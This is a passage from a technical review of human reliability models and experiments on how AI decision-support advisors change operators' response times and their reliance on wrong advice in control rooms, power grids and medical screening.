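Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) estimated multipliers from simulator recordings of 23 nuclear crews. Stress multiplied diagnosis errors by 2.15, close to SPAR-H's value of 2 for high stress, and time constraints multiplied them by 3. Interface quality made almost no difference, with a multiplier of 1.03, while poor teamwork had a multiplier of 11. SPAR-H's largest multiplier for poor work processes, the factor that includes communication within the crew, is only 2. These results suggest that if an advisor changes how crew members talk and check each other's work,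 this could matter more than the quality of its screen. Misleading displays may still be harmful, because a false reading is much more serious than the ordinary differences between good interfaces.

### Error probabilities that rise during a cascade

*Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures* (Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) uses SPAR-H to calculate how operators' errors affect a cascade on a standard test grid with 186 transmission lines.

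Wang and colleagues model the cascade as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. The state consists of the number of failed lines, the conditions the operators are working under, and whether the cascade has stopped. At each step, either the cascade stops or one more line fails. They take the chance of stopping from earlier simulations in which operators always responded correctly, then multiply it by 1 − b × HEP, where HEP is the human error probability and b is a weight for how much errors matter at that stage.

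They use only two of SPAR-H's eight factors, available time and stress. Both get worse as more lines fail, and they get worse sooner if a large line fails. The error probabilities below start from SPAR-H's value of 0.01 for diagnosis.

| Failed lines | Time available | Stress | Human error probability | Weight b | Share of the chance of stopping that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Extra (×0.1) | Nominal (×1) | 0.001 | 10 | 99% |
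| 6 to 10 | Nominal (×1) | High (×2) | 0.02 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 11 to 50 | Minimum (×10) | Extreme (×5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Over 50 | Inadequate | – | 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the last stage, b is zero because the blackout is already so large that operators can't affect it. Wang and colleagues chose larger weights for the early stages because they believe mistakes do the most harm there. But the error probability is so low at first that almost all of the human effect comes from the third stage.

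In a model by Wang and colleagues, human error made large blackouts much more likely. The grid started with two failed lines and demand at 75% of generating capacity. Lines could trip at 30% below their rating, and operators could not disconnect 30% of the demand. With perfect operators, the probability of a blackout fell exponentially with its size, so very large blackouts were extremely rare. With human error, the probability fell much more slowly, with a power-law tail, so large blackouts remained a serious risk.

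The reason is in the third stage, where Wang and colleagues' formulas give this cascade a 6% chance of stopping at each failure if the operators make no errors, and a 1.5% chance if they make errors at the rate in the table. A cascade has 40 chances to stop between its 11th failed line and its 51st. It continues past all 40 about 8% of the time if the operators make no errors and about 55% of the time if they make errors at that rate.

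Wang and colleagues found that the operators' performance didn't always decide whether a cascade stayed small. When demand reached 90% of capacity, the power-law tail appeared even with perfect operators. When lines tripped only close to their rating and operators could disconnect almost any customer, the tail disappeared at every demand level tested, even with human error. Human error shrank the range of safe conditions, but giving operators more freedom to disconnect customers could make up for this. An advisor would therefore be most valuable on a grid between these two extremes, where the outcome depends on how well the operators perform.

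Changing one multiplier is enough to add an advisor to this model. If the advisor changes the time available in the third stage from minimum to nominal, the error probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and the chance that the cascade passes through the stage drops from 55% to about 10%. This effect is much larger than any experiment has measured. It also depends on the base error probability. With SPAR-H's value for action, 0.001, human error in the third stage would remove only 7.5% of the chance of stopping the cascade, leaving little for the advisor to improve.

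The model also applies the error probability afresh after every failure, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the operator's chance of getting the next step right. But an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis may keep acting on it. Suppose that in 5% of cascades, wrong advice prevents the operator from stopping the cascade at any point in the third stage. About 15% of cascades would then pass through the stage, compared with about 11% if the same errors were spread evenly over all cascades. On these numbers, the advisor still helps a great deal, but persistent errors account for a third of the cascades that grow past 50 lines.

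The operators in this model can fail to stop a cascade, but they never make it worse. Their mistakes only reduce the chance of stopping it, and the next line to fail is random whatever they do. An operator who follows bad advice and disconnects the wrong line could overload neighbouring lines, and a lower chance of stopping the cascade doesn't represent that well.

### Why simple models are still useful

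Both shortcuts need few numbers. The lognormal formula needs a median, a σ and a time window, while SPAR-H needs a starting probability and one or two multipliers. For each event class, a model of the advice itself might need the advisor's accuracy and the operator's chances of accepting right advice and wrong advice. If nobody has measured these, the model's detail may only obscure the fact that its inputs are guesses. When a model has only two or three numbers, a reader can see which assumption produced the result and try another.

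Delay is also fairly easy to measure. Training simulators can record when an alarm sounds and when the operator responds, and the same crews can work with and without an advisor. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park) studies how long operators take over small units of work, so that simulations can combine these times to get the time for a whole task. Errors are harder to measure because they are rare. If operators make a diagnosis error once in 100 attempts, an experiment with 20 crews and five faults each would produce about one error, which is too few to show whether an advisor halved the rate. The same 100 attempts would give a good estimate of the median delay.

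Simple models are also quick to run. Wang and colleagues' chain has only 1,488 states, so they could test many combinations of demand, trip settings and limits on disconnecting customers without running a slow power-flow simulator each time. A modeller can just as easily vary the delay or the error probability to see whether the results change.

This is especially useful for finding the most that any advisor could achieve. In Bessani and colleagues' network, even an advisor that eliminated a 20-minute delay and never caused a mistake would cut the yearly interruption by only about 6%. An advisor that is sometimes wrong would do worse. If a 6% improvement isn't worth the cost, a delay-only model is enough to rule the advisor out. If it is worth the cost, a more detailed model of the advice is still needed, because a delay-only model can't show that an advisor is safe.

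### Using both shortcuts together

The two shortcuts work better together, since the lognormal formula covers acting too late and the error probability covers acting on a wrong diagnosis. The operator fails if they are late, or if they are on time but wrong:

P(failure) = P(too late) + (1 − P(too late)) × P(wrong diagnosis)

The analyst should leave SPAR-H's time factor at nominal to avoid counting time twice. The chance of a wrong diagnosis is then 0.01 without an advisor and about 0.035 with one whose advice is misleading 5% of the time. As before, the advisor cuts the median delay from 20 minutes to 10, and σ is 0.8.

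| | 30-minute window | Two-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| Too late, no advisor | 31% | 1.3% |
| Too late, with advisor | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Too late or wrong, no advisor | 31% | 2.2% |
| Too late or wrong, with advisor | 12% | 3.5% |

In the 30-minute window, the delay-only model correctly shows that the advisor reduces failures, but it overstates the benefit. Unassisted operators are late so often that a faster diagnosis outweighs a few more mistakes. In the two-hour window, the model shows the failure rate falling by more than 90%, but the total rate actually rises by more than half, because lateness was not the main problem and the advisor adds a new source of errors.

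An operator with two hours also has more time to notice that the advice is wrong, but the calculation uses the same 50% chance that misleading advice causes an error for both windows. If operators in the longer window caught enough bad advice to bring that chance below about 24%, the advisor would reduce failures there too.

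## What experiments show about diagnosis time and accuracy

The examples so far have assumed that an advisor halves the operator's delay. Measuring the actual effect requires trials in which people handle the same faults with and without an advisor, but few such trials exist. The most informative one used mostly students, and the recent trials with professional operators had between one and nine participants.

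Nuclear researchers were already running such trials in the 1980s, with mixed results. In a 1983 test, 28 operators did no better with a computerised "response tree", a diagram of the ways to restore a safety function using the equipment that still works.

### Three faults in a formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, report an experiment in which 92 people each took a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. They divided the participants into four groups of 23, with different support:

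- plain alarms and paper procedures
- alarms colour-coded by priority, and paper procedures
- colour-coded alarms and on-screen procedures
- colour-coded alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI advisor

The advisor detected the fault early, warned of its possible consequences and listed the recovery steps. The list was much shorter than the normal procedure and suited to the situation. Comparing the AI group with the group that had only on-screen procedures isolates the advisor's effect.

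Two of the faults affected a methanol tank that needs a steady supply of nitrogen to maintain its pressure. In the pressure fault, the automatic control failed and the operator had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the nitrogen fault, the main supply failed. The operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and adjust the methanol pump in the meantime to keep the pressure from falling too far.

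The cooling fault was harder. It set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The operator couldn't repair it from the control room and had to keep the reactor temperature under control for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the plant would supposedly have fixed the cooling.

After exclusions, 87 participants remained. The table compares the 21 in the AI group with the 21 who had on-screen procedures alone. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the advisor had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

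| Effect of adding the AI advisor | Pressure fault | Nitrogen fault | Cooling fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take manual control | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.15) |
| Time to make the main correction | Not significant (p = 0.08) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | – |
| Time to clear the low-pressure alarm | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | – |
| Time before the reactor overheated | – | – | Not significant (p = 0.06) |
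| Failure rate | Not significant (p = 1) | Not significant (p = 1) | Not significant (p = 0.18) |

The advisor clearly made people faster on the two tank faults. Amazu and colleagues made 34 comparisons between these groups, so one or two would probably have been significant by chance, but the results for time are too strong for chance to explain. On the cooling fault, the advisor had no measurable benefit. The AI group may even have kept the reactor running for less time, though that difference fell just short of significance.

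Amazu and colleagues show the times and the raw failure rates only as charts. They do give success rates from two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

| Estimated success rate (network / regression) | Pressure fault | Nitrogen fault | Cooling fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarms, paper procedures | 99% / 94% | 69% / 79% | 22% / 31% |
| Colour-coded alarms, paper procedures | 99% / 96% | 87% / 84% | 52% / 38% |
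| Colour-coded alarms, on-screen procedures | 99% / 96% | 86% / 87% | 36% / 43% |
| Colour-coded alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advisor | 98% / 97% | 91% / 89% | 31% / 45% |

For the cooling fault, the regression ranks the AI group first and the network ranks it third. This is probably because the regression treats the group as a number from one to four, with a single coefficient. That builds in a steady improvement from each group to the next, so the regression can't easily show that people did best with paper procedures. The network doesn't have this restriction, so its estimates are probably the better guide.

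Colour-coding the alarms seems to have helped more with the cooling fault than the AI did. The colours lowered the failure rate (p = 0.03) and lengthened the time before the reactor overheated (p = 0.002). An advisor's measured benefit therefore depends on what it is compared with. If a trial had compared plain alarms with colour-coded alarms plus the AI, researchers might have credited the AI with an improvement that came from the colours.

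### Faster, but no less likely to fail

People responded much faster with the advisor but didn't fail less often. With the pressure fault, the failure rate could hardly fall, because nearly everyone succeeded without the advisor. In a delay-only model, the time window was already long enough for almost every unaided response.

The groups were also too small to detect anything but a very large effect on failures. If three of the 21 people without the advisor had failed on the nitrogen fault, and none of the 21 with the advisor had, the difference would still not have been significant. For the cooling fault, if the true success rate without the advisor was 36%, the advisor would have had to raise it to about 78% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the advisor had no effect on errors.

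A pass-or-fail measure also misses some of the benefit of speed. Outcomes on the nitrogen fault were ranked from safe, through air getting into the tank, to shutdown and implosion, and the AI group had less serious outcomes (p = 0.004). A delay-only model would predict this, since the pressure falls further the longer the operator takes.

However, a quick first action was a poor predictor of eventual success. When Amazu and colleagues used the network to predict failures across all groups and faults, the time to take manual control did not help. The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by the type of fault. The alarm result is partly circular, because a failing operator sets off more alarms. Even so, a simulation should base the operator delay on the time of the action that corrects the fault, rather than the time of the first action. For the pressure fault, the advisor's effect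 on the time of the corrective action was not significant.

A delay-only model doesn't suit the cooling fault, because no single action ends it. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants first tried adjusting the cooling water by hand. When that didn't work, they consulted a supervisor and began managing the reactor temperature. Their success depended on what they did over the next quarter of an hour, so a model of this fault needs to include the operator's probability of keeping control. Starting a minute sooner may not change that probability.

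### Less help with harder tasks

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, found a similar pattern with a language model. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks that involved interpreting manufacturing data. Each participant used either a dashboard of charts and tables or a chat assistant that answered questions about the data. The more complex tasks required people to find and combine more pieces of information.

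The chat assistant reduced participants' reported mental workload and made them faster on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface was consistently more accurate, and participants didn't prefer the assistant as the sole basis for later decisions. People who rated themselves as good with data didn't reliably benefit more or less than others.

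The tasks differed from control-room work because participants worked online with data that stayed the same while they thought, whereas a fault gets worse. Figliè and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to rely on the system but did not record whether they accepted particular answers, so the study cannot show how often people would accept a wrong one. It is still useful to a modeller because a very different kind of advisor, tested on different people, also helped less when the work got harder.

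If this pattern holds in control rooms, a modeller who measures a shorter delay on single faults and applies it throughout a cascade could greatly overstate how many large blackouts an AI advisor prevents. In Wang and colleagues' model, most of the benefit from an advisor that relieved time pressure came after more than ten lines had failed. By then, operators would face many alarms at once, and the formaldehyde experiment found no benefit from the AI under that condition. It would be safer to give each event class its own change in delay and to assume no change for alarm floods until somebody measures one.

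### Trials with professional operators

The Idaho National Laboratory tested a support system with licensed nuclear crews. The system used PRO-AID, Argonne's diagnostic program, to find faults, then highlighted the suspect components on the operators' screens and brought up a procedure. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017), in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, describe two studies with nine operators from one plant.

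In 2016, two three-person crews handled a failed temperature controller on three versions of a control board: the plant's existing analogue board, a modern digital one, and a digital one with the support system. The researchers judged two crews too few for performance measurements, so they interviewed the crews after each run instead. Times would have been hard to compare anyway, because each crew faced much the same fault three times.

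A third crew tried the system in 2017, this time with PRO-AID running live. In one scenario, a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling circuit had a small leak. PRO-AID detected it in 18 seconds, while the plant's own alarms would not have sounded for 26 minutes. The study didn't measure how long a crew would take without the system, and operators might notice the reduced flow before any alarm, so the difference can't be treated as a 26-minute cut in operator delay. PRO-AID also couldn't determine whether the pipe was leaking or blocked, so the crew still had some diagnosis to do. A simulation should use the 18 seconds only as the advisor's detection time and draw the time for the rest of the response separately.

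In another scenario, a pump seal leaked too little to set off any alarm. With the support system, the crew diagnosed the leak within two minutes. Without the system, they might not have noticed it until a routine check, or until it grew. It makes more sense to model this benefit by raising the probability that the operator notices the fault at all. Shortening a delay wouldn't capture it, because without the support system the operator may not respond.

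The operators liked the early warnings but worried that the system could misdirect their attention. For the pipe leak, they thought the highlighted components might distract them from the most useful reading, the reduced flow. They also pointed out that a wrong diagnosis could lead them away from the real cause, but neither study gave them a wrong diagnosis to test this.

There is even less evidence for power grids. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, tested a neural network called ACAT, which recommends actions to prevent overloads and other problems that would follow if a piece of equipment failed. The only participant, a power-systems engineer with control-room experience, solved six scenarios both with and without ACAT, never working on the same one twice in a day.

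The engineer was slightly faster without ACAT, though the difference was not significant. He often disregarded its recommendations and relied on the operations manual and his own knowledge. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. The recommendations also tended to differ from normal operating practice. An experienced operator had reason to doubt some of them, even though the researchers hadn't deliberately included wrong advice.

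The trial had only one participant, so it can't provide a reliable estimate of delay, but it does show how an advisor can fail to reduce it. If checking a recommendation takes one minute and accepting it saves six minutes of diagnosis, the advisor shortens the average delay only when the operator accepts more than one recommendation in six. An operator who rejects them all is a minute slower every time. A model that multiplies the delay by a fixed fraction leaves out this slowdown.

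In their user study of TenneT's GridOptions, Viebahn and colleagues asked eight operators to work through 11 small steps, such as finding an overloaded line and opening a drawing of a substation. All eight finished, four without help, and the group scored 90 out of 100. The study tested whether operators can use the tool, not whether they choose good plans, and it had no comparison group or completion times. A modeller could use it to justify assuming that trained operators rarely get stuck in the software, but not to set a delay or an error rate.

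### Workload

Advisors could also help by making the work less demanding. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for signs of this in 41 participants from the formaldehyde experiment, 21 of whom had the AI advisor. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and those of participants with the advisor were 5–9% smaller while the alarm was active (p = 0.003), after adjustment for each person's pupil size before the first critical alarm. Pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical response did not differ significantly.

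The difference in pupil size was about the same for all three faults, including the cooling fault, where the advisor didn't make people measurably faster or more successful. So if the advisor reduced effort there, it didn't measurably improve results. People may have put less effort into checking the advice, which would be harmful if the advice were wrong. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, so an extra panel on the screen could account for part of the difference.

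The grid trials gave mixed results on mental workload. The heart rate of the engineer who tested ACAT suggested slightly more mental strain with it early in each trial, perhaps because he was scrutinising advice he didn't trust. Three GridOptions users rated their workload at the very bottom of the scale. But they were planning for the next day, and Viebahn and colleagues note that a more stressful situation could give different results. Two of the three were also chosen because they had done very well in the earlier test.

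None of the studies supports using results like these to lower the stress multiplier in SPAR-H, because none measured how many errors participants made at a given pupil size or heart rate.

### Students, short training and expected faults

Most of the participants in the formaldehyde plant experiment were master's students in chemical engineering. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants watched a five-minute video and then had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures. A short list of steps probably helps someone who has just learned the procedures more than an operator who has practised them for years, so the experiment may overstate how much time an advisor saves professionals. Students may also be more willing to follow advice than the engineer who tested ACAT, who had his own way of solving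 the problem.

Short training could also have the opposite effect. People who have used an advisor for only an hour haven't learned when it helps. Professionals might get more out of it after several months, when they would also know which faults it misdiagnoses.

Everyone met the faults in the same order, from easiest to hardest. The nitrogen fault was a variation on the pressure fault, so people had just practised something similar. They may have been tired by the time they reached the cooling fault. Some of the differences between the faults could therefore come from the order rather than the difficulty.

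The researchers' questions are another complication. While the plant kept running, they asked participants in each run which alarm mattered most, what had caused it and what would happen next. They asked most groups at set times, usually around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, but they asked the AI group straight after particular actions. They also asked the AI group what the advisor was suggesting and whether it was clear. Answering takes time, and the questions may have drawn people's attention to the advice.

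The experiment differs most from a real control room in how often faults occur. The fault started 60 seconds into each run, and participants knew they were there to deal with one. A real operator may go through many quiet shifts before a serious fault. Detection therefore probably takes longer in a real control room than in the trials, with or without an advisor. The advisor's benefit there is harder to predict. It could help a bored operator much more than an alert student, or the operator might have stopped paying attention to it.

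False alarms make the second possibility more likely. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one shift out of 100, and the advisor raises a false alarm in 5% of the other shifts. Over 100 shifts, it would give about five false warnings and at most one real one, so more than 80% of its warnings would be false. An operator who had learned this might reasonably look at something else first. Participants in a trial with a fault in every run could not learn this.

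### From trial data to a delay distribution

The formaldehyde experiment is still useful to modellers because its raw data are public. The *Experiment data* files record when each alarm sounded and how each operator responded. A modeller can use them to fit a lognormal distribution to the delays for each group and fault, and so estimate both the median and the spread, σ. The published p-values show that the advisor shortened some delays, but not by how much or whether the delays became more consistent.

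The published times run from the start of the fault, not from the first alarm, and some people fixed the fault before any alarm sounded. If a simulation starts its clock at the alarm, these people have negative delays, which a lognormal distribution can't produce. The simplest solution is to start the simulation's clock at the fault too. The gain from the advisor will then include earlier detection as well as any faster diagnosis.

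Some operators also have no response time because they never acted. For the nitrogen fault, the researchers recorded an error when an operator never switched to the backup supply. Fitting the delay distribution only to operators who switched would make the group look faster than it was. The modeller should either treat the missing responses as delays longer than the run or include a separate probability that an operator never acts.

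Estimates from a group of 21 people will be rough. If the fitted median is ten minutes and σ is 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about seven to 14 minutes for the median and from about 0.6 to 1.2 for σ. With a 30-minute window, the chance of being late would range from 4% to 17% across that interval for σ alone. A simulation should try several values instead of relying on the best estimate.

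The absolute times come from students at one simulated plant, so a modeller shouldn't use them unadjusted for a power grid. The ratio of the median time with the advisor to the median without it may transfer somewhat better. If the advisor cut the students' median by 30%, a modeller could try cutting the professionals' own median by 30%, by less, and not at all. The spread of times should come from professionals where possible, because a mixed group of students and a few experienced engineers may vary more than trained crews do.

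The files also record whether people adopted each recommendation, which gives a first estimate of underreliance. Underreliance seems to have varied between faults, judging by how many procedures people opened. The AI group opened significantly fewer than the group without the advisor for the pressure fault, but there was no significant difference for the other two faults, so people may have gone back to checking the full instructions.

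The experiment may not have tested overreliance, since its published descriptions mention no case in which the advisor was deliberately made to give a wrong diagnosis. More participants wouldn't have solved this, because all of them faced the same three faults. An advisor that misdiagnoses one fault in 20 would have about an 86% chance of getting all three right, leaving no wrong diagnoses for operators to accept. Researchers can estimate the advisor's error rate without participants by running it on many different faults, but to estimate how often operators catch its errors, they need trials that deliberately include wrong advice.

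## How operators respond when the advice is wrong

Trials with wrong advice are rare in control rooms. Researchers have mostly run them in medicine, with mammograms or tissue samples, and online, with invented diseases or pictures of aircraft. People in these trials judge one fixed case at a time, whereas an operator watches a fault develop and may notice that a remedy isn't working. Modellers therefore can't use the percentages from these trials directly in a grid simulation. They can use the same measures of reliance and, more tentatively, some of the findings about which conditions make reliance better or worse.

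### Telling good reliance from bad

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked people for a judgment, showed them the advice and then let them change their minds. When the first judgment is right and the advice is wrong, or the other way round, there are four main outcomes:

| First judgment | Advice | Keeps first judgment | Switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
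| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the advisor |

Two rates summarise the table. The first is how often people keep a correct judgment when the advice is wrong, and the second is how often they accept correct advice after an initial error. Someone who ignores the advisor scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who always follows the advice scores 0% and 100%.

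Cases where the operator's first judgment and the advice agree don't count towards either rate, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. Suppose each fault has two possible diagnoses, an operator is right 80% of the time, an advisor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of faults even if the operator never looks at the advice. If both are wrong from the start, that is still a joint failure, even though the advice didn't change the operator's mind.

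The 46 people in von Felten and colleagues' experiment had little medical knowledge and used two advisors, each of which was wrong in half of the cases. One advisor's errors were spread across three diseases. The other kept suggesting dengue fever, which is very rare in Europe. With the first advisor, people kept 58% of their right judgments against wrong advice and accepted right advice after 55% of their errors. With the second, they kept 75% of their right judgments but accepted right advice after only 12% of their errors. Since both advisors were wrong equally often, the difference came from the pattern of errors. Once people noticed the second advisor's pattern, they seem to have disregarded its advice even when it was right.

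### Experts and cadets who gave up a right answer

Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, partly because genetic tests need a minimum share to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this share in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing.

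With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 to 12 percentage points. But in 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI ended up on the wrong side of the threshold along with it. The AI corrected an expert's mistake in only 29.

The chance of following wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 judgments include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the AI was wrong on five of the 20 images, and the experts alone were right about those 80% of the time, it could have misled them in 112 judgments, and the 38 that changed are 34% of those. But experts don't always give the same answer twice, and nobody judged the images a second time without the AI, so some of the 38 judgments might have changed anyway.

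The AI misled experts in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The countdown seemed to make these errors larger, with an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this could be chance. There is better evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (p = 0.017). More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

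When deciding on an amount, such as how much power to cut, an operator in a hurry may be no more likely to follow a bad recommendation, but may shift their decision further towards it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for factors such as age and practice scores.

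These rates include people who were wrong before they saw the advice. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, which is barely better than guessing. If they did about as well in the test, then when wrong advice contradicted a right answer, the cadets gave up that answer roughly 11% of the time and the civilians 35%. With accuracy that low, the civilians also had good reason to take advice.

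Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but Kahn and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to West Point, and they tested the civilians three years earlier. The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the advisor as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in training, while the civilians switched equally often in both cases. Control-room staff might also benefit from knowing which faults their advisor has been tested on.

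Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure includes people who were right from the start and had nothing to change, so it is a poor measure of underreliance.

### When the advisor misses the problem

An advisor can also mislead people by giving no warning. In breast screening, a computer aid marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer. They deliberately included many cancers that the aid had missed. It had left nine unmarked and marked the wrong place on 11. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the aid.

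For the nine unmarked cancers, readers with the aid made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on an X-ray. Without those six, the figures were 33% and 54%.

Alberdi and colleagues ran the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The readers with the aid also did worse on cancers that it had marked correctly, at 81% against 90%. That difference wasn't significant, but if it reflects a difference between the two groups, the missing marks would account for about 12 of the 21 percentage points.

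The readers knew the aid from an earlier trial, in which it had missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody warned them that it would now miss two-thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual share and five found its marks more useful than before. An advisor's accuracy might similarly drop if the plant has changed since its training, and operators might keep relying on it.

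In a control room, the equivalent is an advisor that reports normal operation during a fault, as Kim's classifier for the simulated chemical plant sometimes did. A delay-only model leaves out the possibility that this could reassure the operator, who then checks the readings less closely and finds the fault later than they would have without an advisor, or not at all.

### When following the advisor makes sense

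In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue that words like "overreliance" and "complacency" can mislabel reasonable use of a reliable aid. Overreliance, in the sense of accepting wrong advice, is an outcome that sensible behaviour can produce, so it is not by itself evidence that an operator was lazy.

Suppose one disturbance in ten is serious, and an advisor flags 90% of the serious ones and 20% of the rest. If the advisor doesn't flag a disturbance, the chance that it is serious falls from 10% to 1.4%. An operator with other work to do is right to spend less time on unflagged disturbances, but will sometimes miss a serious fault as a result. Similarly, if an advisor is right 95% of the time and an operator alone is right 80% of the time, accepting every diagnosis cuts the operator's errors from 20 in 100 to 5, and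 in all 5 the advisor and the operator are both wrong.

Alberdi and colleagues describe other causes that don't involve trusting the aid. A screening programme can recall only so many patients, so if the aid leads to more recalls, readers may become less willing to recall patients whose cases it hasn't marked. Dismissing false marks also takes time, which can make readers perform worse even on cases where the aid is right.

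Warning operators about complacency won't fix these problems. Requiring them to record their own diagnosis before they see the advice might keep them looking for themselves, but it adds work and could increase the time pressure. Alberdi and colleagues also point out that an aid can reduce errors overall while increasing them for one type of case, which is another reason to estimate reliance separately for each event class.

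### Fast answers and skipped checks

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people rely on AI more carefully when more depends on the answer. Fifty-two people who do small online tasks for pay diagnosed an invented disease in 40 pictures of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of the pictures. One group could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other could lose £4.50 if it fell below 90%, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

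Both groups decided faster with the AI. The high-stakes group took longer over these decisions than the low-stakes group, but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The median participant kept a correct diagnosis despite wrong advice from the AI 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

When stakes were low, people who took longer relied less on the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Each standard deviation of extra time was associated with roughly triple the odds of keeping a right diagnosis against wrong advice, but about 40% lower odds of accepting right advice after an error. When stakes were high, the published estimates support the conclusion that the benefit of extra time disappeared, but not Johnson's stronger conclusion that people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.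 Johnson also didn't control how long people took, so they may have spent longer on harder pictures.

Still, an advisor can shorten the operator delay by leading operators to skip checks. Suppose it takes two minutes to read and accept a diagnosis, and another four to check it against the instruments. Operators who check catch 70% of wrong diagnoses, and those who don't catch 10%. If half of them check, the average delay is four minutes and operators miss 60% of wrong diagnoses. If only a quarter check, the delay falls to three minutes and they miss 75%. A model that measures only delay would score this change as an improvement.

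A quick response can also come from an experienced operator who recognises the fault at once. To tell the difference, researchers running simulator trials need to record which readings operators looked at before accepting the advice, as well as how long they took.

### How easily experts are misled

Professionals might be much harder to mislead than crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's advice over one's own judgment, and four without. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that tested experts on tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence, and the four studies without automation bias all tested experts this way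 too. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias comes from participants who have no reason to review the advice properly.

The experiments with wrong advice can be put on roughly the same scale:

| Experiment | Participants | Right answers lost when the advisor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, high stakes | Crowd workers | 67% |
| Johnson, low stakes | Crowd workers | 58% |
| von Felten and colleagues, varied errors | Lay people | 42% |
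| Kahn and colleagues | Civilians | About 35% |
| von Felten and colleagues, repeated dengue errors | Lay people | 25% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | Breast-screening staff | About 20–40% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | About 11% |

The figures for the study by Kahn and colleagues use the practice scores. The range for breast-screening staff depends on how much of the gap comes from differences between the readers. The tasks also varied in difficulty, and the advisors varied in how often they were wrong.

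The table gives some support to the idea that training and expertise help, but the breast-screening staff were professionals doing a familiar task, and they still seem to have given many wrong answers because marks were missing. Low motivation can't be the whole explanation either, since Johnson's crowd workers did no better when they had more money at stake, although a few pounds is hardly comparable to responsibility for a power grid. Ziadeh and Knoche's count is also limited, because most of the studies that found automation bias used forecasting tasks, which are harder than diagnosis, and only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts their systems were meant for.

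For trained operators who can check the advice, 10% to 40% seems a reasonable starting range for how often they follow wrong advice. Setting the rate to zero because operators are experts goes well beyond the evidence.

### How reliance changes with use

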